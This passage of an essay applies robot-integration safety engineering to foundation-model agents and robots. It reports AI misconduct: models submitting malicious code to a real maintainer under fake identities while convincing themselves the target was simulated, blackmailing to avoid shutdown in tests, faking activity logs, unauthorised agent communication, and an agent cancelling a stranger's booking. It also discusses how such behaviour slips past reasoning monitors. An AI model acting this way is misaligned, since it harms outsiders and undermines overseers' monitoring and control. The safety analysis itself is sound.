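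McDermid and colleagues also try to express developers' concerns in safety engineering terms. Google DeepMind sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to fully automate a cyberattack. McDermid and colleagues compare these capabilities, which in engineering terms are neither hazards nor failures, to a "particular risk", a single failure with far-reaching consequences, such as a jet engine that bursts and cuts the aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines. They add that autonomy can be harmful, useful or pointless depending on the application, so the capability alone doesn't determine the risk.

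They suggest that model developers and the engineers who use their models could usefully share information in both directions, and mention a language model fine-tuned to plan voyages for crewless ships. Suppose the model's developer reports that it often misreads numbers in tables. The ship's engineers can identify a specific danger this creates, a route through water that is too shallow, and add a depth check that doesn't use the model. If they then discover that the model and its guardrail misread the same tables, they can warn the developer that the guardrail is a poor backup. The developer would otherwise have had little reason to test nautical tables.

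### Where the robot comparison is weakest

A robot arm stops when someone breaks the light curtain, and it doesn't look for another way to reach the tray, because it has no aims. The engineer who positions the curtain can therefore assume that the arm won't respond to the curtain's position. An AI agent with a difficult task may try approaches that nobody planned, including ways around its safeguards, so its builder can't make the same assumption about a filter or a permission screen.

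Some hazards also arise before any integrator is involved. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that an advanced AI could do serious damage during development or testing, whereas other products mostly do harm after release. Korzekwa adds that an AI's behaviour at those stages is an unreliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. The paper therefore criticises proposals that treat AI like other products, though Korzekwa still finds it plausible that an effective approach will include rules modelled on product safety.

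Theft of the model is the clearest case, because the builder of the payment assistant can do nothing about it. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model without any integrator's filters, approval steps or monitoring. McDermid and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's security controls focus on preventing such theft.

Misconduct by a model inside the company that developed it is less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its Claude models during evaluations and internal use. Those actions didn't require an outside integrator, but somebody still gave each model its tools and network access. The developer was acting as its own integrator, so the lesson from robot cells applies to it too, and it has to apply that lesson before it sells the model.

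Repairing the model is also more efficient than having each firm add its own filter. If 5,000 firms build on a model that sometimes obeys hidden instructions, one repair by the developer can reach all of them, whereas separate filters would vary in quality and some firms would add none. The repair reaches only firms that use the developer's current version, since copies already downloaded don't change. It may also invalidate the firms' own tests, as the update to System A did in Schnurr's hospital example.

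Many integrators couldn't make the repair themselves, or even see that it was needed. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read a model's output and written reasoning may therefore catch less. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activations. Customers who use a closed model over the internet normally can't access those activations, so only the developer can run such a monitor.

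### Whether good conduct carries over to new settings

A developer's claim that its model behaves well is useful to an integrator only if the claim holds in systems the developer never tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how different kinds of training affect whether good behavior carries over to untested situations, mostly with two older Anthropic models. Their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

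Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests helped surprisingly little. It worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. In a third set of examples, quite unlike the tests, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
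|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Same, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% or less |

The training methods in the last two rows produced similar test scores but different results on a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct, while training on test-like cases brought no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. An integrator who sees only a score near zero can't tell which kind of training produced it.

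Small differences in the training examples had a large effect. Before using the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. When they skipped that step, misconduct rose to 19%, close to its starting rate.

Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, which was adequate for chatbots but not for agents. Adding tool descriptions to the training examples helped, even though the tasks never required the tools. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This matters because integrators routinely give their products their own names. The finding comes from one test of an older model, but checking for the effect would take little effort.

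Lindsey, writing seven months later for the same company, is less optimistic, and says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show only that some training can carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report some encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and an integrator also has to worry about failures that researchers can't yet measure.

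Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. That helps explain why Barrett and colleagues knew of no component safety case based on a model's good aims.

### The July 2026 test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally produced evidence for both sides in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models a security exercise in which an agent has to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding protected data. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

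#### What the set-up contributed

AISI combined the model, the tools and the network, so in robotics terms it was the integrator. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that block dangerous activity, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Its security team found out when an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

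#### What the model contributed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Under broadly the same conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI also notes that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

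In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI to examine the model's part in it. On long tasks, the scaffold periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, though when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

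Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

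They also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less.

The models' reasons for not attacking also differed. When Mythos 5 gave up, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A test that counted only completed attacks would score these two outcomes as equally safe, but Mythos 5 stopped largely because of obstacles in its environment and might attack in a system with fewer of them.

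#### How AISI and Anthropic divide the blame

Both organisations point to the model and the test setup. AISI's August report lists the agent's persistence and AISI's own configuration as causes. In October, AISI (2026) called the failure of alignment an additional dimension of the incident, and maintained that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's first public statement, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), focused on how to evaluate capable agents safely. In its October account, Anthropic mentions the open internet and the disabled safeguards, but examines what the incident reveals about the model's alignment.

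Anthropic takes a similar view of four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but adds that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of defence fail.

That incident also shows how a flaw in a model can disable a safeguard around it. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. An integrator who multiplied the model's failure rate by the monitor's would have badly underestimated the risk. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

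The organisations differ more about why newer models do better. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in its newer models and suggests that improved training is responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that newer models do better because they recognise the tests. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while more recent Anthropic models considered this much more often. Until someone separates the two explanations, a low attack rate in these simulations is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it believed its situation was real.

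AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs tests. These measures protect outsiders from any model AISI runs, whatever safety properties the model itself has, but not from Mythos 5 when it runs on another company's network.

### Sorting the properties

The table assigns some of the properties discussed so far to the place where someone can best show them.

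| Property | Best shown for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses content that is harmful in any context | Model | The intended use makes no difference |
| Lacks a dangerous capability, such as automating a cyberattack | Model | Users can exploit it without an integrator |
| Weights are safe from theft | Model, through the developer's security | A thief bypasses every downstream safeguard |
| Pays only approved accounts | System | Depends on the list and on every payment passing through the check |
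| Keeps phishing emails from their targets | System | The harmful page is outside the model's view |
| Cannot reach outside computers | System | Network controls work whatever the model attempts |
| Resists hidden instructions | Both | The rate depends on the model and on the prompts, documents and tools around it |
| Stays within its assigned task | Both | The integrator sets the limits and the model has to respect them |
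| Reveals misconduct in its written reasoning | Both | A monitor is useful only if the reasoning is informative |

The second row needs a qualification because a capability test shows only the least that a model can do. An integrator's tools and scaffold may get more out of the model. A developer can therefore establish that a model has a dangerous capability, but can rule one out only for the configurations it tried.

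For the properties that need both, the integrator still has to test even when there is good evidence about the model, but that evidence affects how much it must rely on other safeguards. An integrator whose agent should stay on one task might choose Opus 5 over Mythos 5 because of AISI's results. It would still have to close the network connections that the task doesn't need, since Opus 5's rate of 1% comes from simulations that the model may have recognised as tests.

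## How to validate a system built on a foundation model

An integrator who has picked a well-behaved model still has to show that the finished system is safe. Robot integrators follow a fairly settled order, in which they define the intended use, list the hazards of the whole cell, check what the suppliers assumed, add safeguards, test and monitor the result, and repeat the affected steps after a change. Builders of AI systems can follow the same order. These steps are hardest to apply to a robot cell in which a foundation model chooses the motions, because the integrator can't read a program to see what the arm will do.

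Suppose a workshop heats steel brackets to 180 °C in an oven. A robot arm takes them out, sets them on a rack to cool, and later moves them to a table, where an inspector picks them up by hand. An operator types requests such as "put the small brackets on the table", and a vision-language-action model turns these requests and camera images into arm movements.

### The use, the configuration and the hazards

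The integrator starts by writing down what the cell is for, which is handling five types of bracket, none heavier than 3 kg, with only trained adults working nearby. The integrator records the configuration just as precisely, including the exact version of the model, the text that the scaffold adds to each request, the gripper, the camera positions and the settings of the arm's safety functions. Camera positions matter because moving a camera changes the images the model receives and may change what the arm does, whereas it would not affect a conventional program with fixed coordinates.

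Some of the hazards are familiar, such as the arm striking someone, but others come from the objects it leaves behind. The workshop treats a bracket as safe to hold at 40 °C. If the gap between a bracket's temperature and the room's 20 °C halves every 12 minutes, a bracket at 180 °C takes 36 minutes to cool to 40 °C. An arm could put a 180 °C bracket gently on the table without breaking any speed or force limit, and ten minutes later the bracket would still be at about 110 °C.

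*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such dangers by the stage at which the robot should have acted differently. Before the arm moves anything, one bracket may be holding up another. While moving, the arm may knock something over. Afterwards, it may leave a bracket sticking out over the edge of the table. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 13 categories of hazard, including excessive force and unsafe closeness to heat. An integrator could use these categories as a checklist.

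The integrator then compares the hazards with what the suppliers assumed. The arm's maker states stopping times for given loads and speeds, and the integrator can measure those. The model's developer might report that the model completes 95% of tabletop tasks. Luo and colleagues point out that such scores usually mean only that the object ended up in the right place. Relying on the score also means assuming that everything on the table is safe to touch. This model receives only images and text, and a steel bracket at 180 °C looks much like a cold one, so even a perfect model with those inputs couldn't tell which brackets were ready for the inspector.

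### What speed, force and zone limits can bound

A safety-rated limit is one that meets a required performance level, such as level d. The arm's safety controller enforces these limits separately from the software that plans its motions. If the model commands a movement that is too fast or leaves the permitted zone, the controller stops the arm. The arm needs some distance to stop, so the integrator sets the zone's boundary slightly inside the one the arm must not cross.

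The calculation for the light curtain also still works, but it must use the worst-case stopping time. Suppose the arm stops within 0.60 seconds on the path that a programmer would have chosen, but takes 0.75 seconds when it is fully stretched and carrying the heaviest bracket at the highest permitted speed. The model might choose that posture, so the simplified formula gives 1600 × 0.75 = 1200 mm instead of 960 mm. The workshop has to give up another 240 mm of floor or lower the speed limit, but the protection then holds whatever the model does.

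| Danger | Can speed, force and zone limits bound it? |
|---|---|
| The arm hits someone who has walked through the light curtain | Yes, if the distance allows for the slowest stop |
| The arm swings into a walkway | Yes |
| The arm presses a hand against the rack | Partly; the injury also depends on the shapes of the gripper and bracket |
| The gripper lets go of a bracket in mid-swing | Partly; a lower speed shortens the throw |
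| The arm pulls out a bracket that was holding up others | No |
| The arm leaves a bracket over the edge of the table | No |
| The arm leaves a hot bracket where someone will touch it | Only if the zone excludes every such place |

### Keeping hot brackets away from the inspector

The easiest safeguard to add would be a sentence in the model's instructions. Luo and colleagues tested this on four models controlling a simulated robot arm. Each of their 97 tasks had a direct but unsafe way to finish and at least one safe way. In one task, the robot had to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rested on the can. The models received the plain instruction, one that added a general request to be safe, or one that spelled out the danger.

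| Instruction | Task completed | Completed safely | Unsafe share of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.7% | 9.8% | 70.8% |
| With a general request to be safe | 33.7% | 10.1% | 70.0% |
| With the danger spelled out | 22.0% | 5.9% | 73.2% |

Spelling out the danger made the models less likely to finish the tasks safely, perhaps because they follow long instructions poorly. The researchers built a trap into every task, so the shares of unsafe results don't show how often models act unsafely in ordinary work. They are still a good reason not to count an instruction as a safeguard.

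A better option is a separate check on each action before the arm carries it out. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, borrow this idea from robotics and call the checking program an observer. Ideally, it lets through only the actions in this set:

A_safe(s) = { a : f(s, a, ξ) is safe for every ξ }

Here, s is the current state, a is a proposed action, ξ is any disturbance the designers considered, and f gives the resulting state. In the bracket cell, the observer would block any movement that could end with a hot bracket on the table. To do so, it needs a temperature sensor, because s has to include the bracket's temperature.

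Ramnauth and colleagues describe three uses of their observer: small talk, therapy for autistic adults at home, and calming distressed pupils at school. In small talk, it kept a language model to brief, casual replies. With instructions alone, the model drifted back into giving information. During the home therapy, the safest action was often to do nothing, for example when the system detected several people in conversation. The researchers say that these uses are demonstrations and don't definitively validate the design. None involved heavy or hot objects, and the observer relied on estimates of qualities such as tone and frustration, which are much harder to measure than temperature.

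The surest protection is to remove the arm's ability to cause the harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking software didn't check who was entitled to cancel a reservation, so the agent cancelled the reservation of the person at the front of the list and couldn't restore it. Such a check would have stopped any agent from cancelling it, however the agent reasoned.

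For the brackets, the integrator can put the table outside the arm's zone and pass the brackets out through a hatch that unlocks only when a sensor reads below 40 °C. This protection doesn't depend on the model, but it does depend on the sensor working and detecting the hottest bracket in the hatch, and on the brackets having no other way out. The lock is a safety function that needs its own performance level, and the integrator has to test difficult cases, such as a hot bracket hidden behind a cold one.

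Lu and Bengio propose a similar arrangement for AI agents in general. Software around the model would limit its tools, permissions and network connections. Before an important action, independent checks would determine whether the agent proceeds, makes a new plan, calls a person or falls back to something safer. One of the checks could be a second model that only predicts consequences and has no goals of its own. Lu and Bengio support the proposal with an analysis of recent incidents but haven't tested the complete design.

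### Tasks that nobody has written in advance

Part 2 of ISO 10218 counts the task program as part of the robot application. In the bracket cell, the task program doesn't exist until the operator types a request, so the integrator can't validate each task beforehand.

A foundation model may not refuse dangerous requests. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated household robots with 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. A language model planned the steps and a conventional program carried them out. The study compared nine designs for the planning software, all running on GPT-4. The most cautious design refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that spelled out what to do, such as breaking a vase. Six of the nine refused none or almost none.

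Many of the dangerous tasks failed anyway, and Yin and colleagues estimated why. Suppose a robot succeeds at a share θ of the safe tasks it attempts, and recognises and avoids the danger in a share α of the dangerous ones. It should then succeed at θ(1 − α) of the dangerous tasks. A robot that succeeds at 60% of safe tasks and 45% of dangerous ones would have an α of 25%. In all nine designs, bad planning prevented more harm than refusal and deliberate avoidance combined. A model that plans better would therefore complete more of the dangerous tasks, unless it also became more cautious.

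GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may refuse far more often. But refusal wouldn't solve the workshop's problem, because "Put the small brackets on the table" is a reasonable request that is dangerous only when the brackets are hot.

A more dependable approach is to restrict requests to a list of permitted moves. The cell has five types of bracket and four places to put them: the oven, the rack, the scrap bin and the hatch. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to move one type of bracket from one place to another, and an integrator can test them all. But there are 216,000 sequences of three moves, far too many to test.

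The integrator can avoid testing sequences of moves by using a rule that holds after every move if it held before. Suppose the rack has one slot per bracket and a switch in each slot. A short program allows a move to the rack only if the destination slot is empty, and stops the cell if the switches show afterwards that the bracket isn't properly in place. If every move starts and ends with at most one bracket in each slot, then so does any sequence of moves, and no bracket on the rack ever supports another. This works like the contracts between parts described earlier, but it covers only what the rule mentions. A scrap bin that fills up a little with each move would need its own rule.

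This takes away some of the flexibility the workshop bought the model for. The operator can still phrase requests freely, and the model can still handle a bracket lying at an odd angle, but nobody can ask for a 61st kind of move until the integrator has tested it.

### Testing the assembled cell

A test that records only whether the arm finished its task will miss any safety rules it broke along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to ordinary simulated tasks without building in traps. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks but broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. In simulated kitchens, nine models broke a rule in 38% to 56% of their successful runs.

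The rules were strict. Pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 mm counted as a violation, and so did a contact force above 200 newtons, so many of the violations would have hurt nobody. Fan and colleagues therefore also measured how severe each one was:

severity = (measured value − limit) ÷ (severe value − limit), with a maximum of 1

For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe value is 400. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. An integrator could use the same scale to decide which failures to fix first.

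Neither benchmark would catch the hot bracket. Fan and colleagues didn't score heat or closeness to people, and Luo and colleagues watched each scene for only five seconds after the task ended. The integrator has to write a test for the hot bracket, and can run it safely by using cold brackets and making the sensor report a high temperature. Much of the testing has to happen on the real arm. Luo and colleagues worked only in simulation. Fan and colleagues added a small trial on a real arm, and there too some runs completed the task unsafely.

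Testing can support only modest claims about the model. If the arm makes no serious mistake in n independent and representative runs, the integrator can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. Running each of the 60 moves 50 times gives 3,000 runs, which takes 100 hours at two minutes a run and, if there are no serious mistakes, supports a rate below 1 in 1,000. Performance level d requires less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Testing the model to that level would take three million hours, or more than 340 years, so it isn't realistic to treat the model as a safety function.

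When a test fails, the integrator also needs to know why. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that testing a model misses the parts around it, while testing the finished application shows that something went wrong but often not where. They imagine an employee who tells a company chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about late-night work, another firm's service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine such "cascades" of components as a whole, though they propose this as a research direction and haven't tried it. In the bracket cell, examining the cascade would mean recording what passes between the operator's request, the list of moves, the model, the sensors and the safety controller.

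Practical experience in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot led to similar advice. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers concluded that the risks worth testing depend on the setting, and that hardly anyone already has suitable test data, so participants usually have to create it. They recommended checking intermediate steps as well as final outputs. They also found language models useful for judging test results, but only when used with skill and caution. The pilot supports a way of testing, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that integrators could apply to their own systems.

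### Monitoring the cell in use

Testing can't cover everything that will happen in the workshop, so the cell also needs a monitor and a safe fallback for when it detects trouble. Zheng and colleagues recommend an established design called Simplex. The foundation model controls the machine while certain conditions hold. If one of them fails, the machine switches to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. In the bracket cell, that controller might lower the arm slowly to an empty slot and stop.

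The monitor has to act early enough, because stopping the arm is a good response to a dangerous movement but does nothing about a bracket that is already on the table. Zheng and colleagues add that if the cameras or the model miss an object, later steps can be correct for a scene that differs from the real one. They also warn that an alarm threshold chosen from test results provides evidence but no guarantee. Simplex is one layer of their proposed "assurance stack", which combines contracts between parts, testing and formal proof. The stack is a research agenda, and they report no trial of the whole stack.

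AI models aren't yet good enough to be the only monitor. *SafeCasa* (2026) reports that training vision-language models on labelled examples made them better at recognising when a robot's handling becomes unsafe, but they still fell short, especially on recordings of robots controlled by learned policies. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests whether such models can judge the risk that a robot will hit a person. Depth data and extra camera views helped only under certain conditions, and the models failed in the same ways when the tests were repeated in the real world. Such a monitor could give extra warnings, but it can't replace the light curtain.

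The monitor's records should also come from outside the system it monitors. Lu and Bengio describe tests at OpenAI in 2026 in which AI agents developed ways to make an activity log show one command when they had run another. They suggest copying actions and sensor data to a separate monitor through a one-way channel that the agent can't write to. For the arm, this could mean recording joint positions directly from its sensors and ignoring the model's account of what it did.

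Someone also has to act on the records. OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication between its agents in May, according to Lu and Bengio, but didn't begin a broader investigation until July. The workshop could decide in advance that if the hatch blocks three hot brackets in a day, the cell stops until the integrator has found the cause.

### When the supplier updates the model

A robot arm stays much the same after delivery, but a model that a supplier hosts can change overnight. *Version pinning*, which means requesting one fixed version instead of the latest, gives the integrator time to test, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. They may also change the filters around a model without changing its version number. An integrator that runs a copy of the model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, but has to install any fixes itself.

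Updating a model can break a product even if the new version is better on average. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version started putting formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but they would have broken a product that ran the code automatically.

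Replacing a system's foundation model can make it safer in some ways and less safe in others. *SafeMind* (2025) includes results for one of the planning designs from SafeAgentBench, with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. Refusals of hazardous tasks with detailed instructions rose from 0% to 37%, while refusals of abstractly worded ones fell from 31% to 13%. Different teams ran the two sets of tests, so differences in their methods may explain part of the change. Still, the results fit poorly with Yin and colleagues' finding that replacing the language model makes little difference to safety.

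A replacement from another supplier carries the same risk. In the tabletop tests by Fan and colleagues, GR00T-N1.7 had a task success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but it broke safety rules in 28.0% of runs, compared with 22.6% for OpenVLA-7B. A workshop that chose between the two on task success alone would have picked the less safe model.

The integrator should decide in advance what triggers a retest. A new model version does, and so does any change to the scaffold's instructions, the tools, the cameras or the range of brackets. Events in use can also trigger one, such as an injury, an unexplained stop, or a supplier's notice about a newly discovered failure. If the supplier won't announce changes, the integrator can run a short fixed set of tests every morning and compare the results with earlier ones.

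### Which evidence can be reused

If the supplier updated the model monthly and each full test took 100 hours, repeating every test after each update would take the workshop 1,200 hours a year. But much of the evidence doesn't depend on the model, so it stays valid when the model changes.

| Change | Evidence that stays valid | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Stopping times, curtain distance, zone limits, hatch tests | Tests of the 60 moves |
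| New instructions in the scaffold | The same | Tests of the 60 moves |
| Moved camera | The same | Tests of the 60 moves; any monitoring that uses the camera |
| Heavier gripper | Hatch tests | Stopping times, curtain distance, grip, contact limits and the 60 moves |
| Thicker bracket within the weight limit | Stopping times and curtain distance, if its size doesn't affect them | Cooling time, hatch tests, grip and the moves with that bracket |

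Zheng and colleagues propose letting engineers skip part of the retesting if the updated component meets the same contract as the old one. Nobody can currently prove this for a large model, but the hatch's contract includes no assumptions about the model, so a new version can't violate it. Each safeguard of this kind costs money once and then reduces the testing needed at every update.

When the model changes, the payment assistant's check against the list of approved accounts likewise needs no new tests, but the builder has to remeasure how often the assistant misreads an amount.

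The workshop can also reduce the remaining testing. It can pin the model version and accept two updates a year instead of twelve, which cuts testing from 1,200 hours a year to 200. It can start with five runs of each move, which takes 10 hours, and reject a bad update before doing the other 90 hours of tests. Simulation can replace some runs if the integrator has compared it with the real arm.

Validating a small change to a scaffold takes less work than a complete retest. If an agent has ten memory items, ten prompts and ten tools, adding one more item creates 120 new combinations across these three groups, while a complete retest would cover 1,420. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps a map of risky combinations and updates only the part that a change affects. In their experiments, it left at most 1.27% of the eligible combinations unsafe and needed to check only 20% to 34%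 of the agent's proposed actions.

The cost objection is strongest for hazards that no outside limit covers. If the gripper's hold on a bracket depends on how the model grasps it, the integrator needs new test runs to find out whether the latest version still grasps it well. An integrator who can't afford those runs can keep the old version for as long as the supplier allows, or put up a solid guard so that a dropped bracket can't reach anyone.
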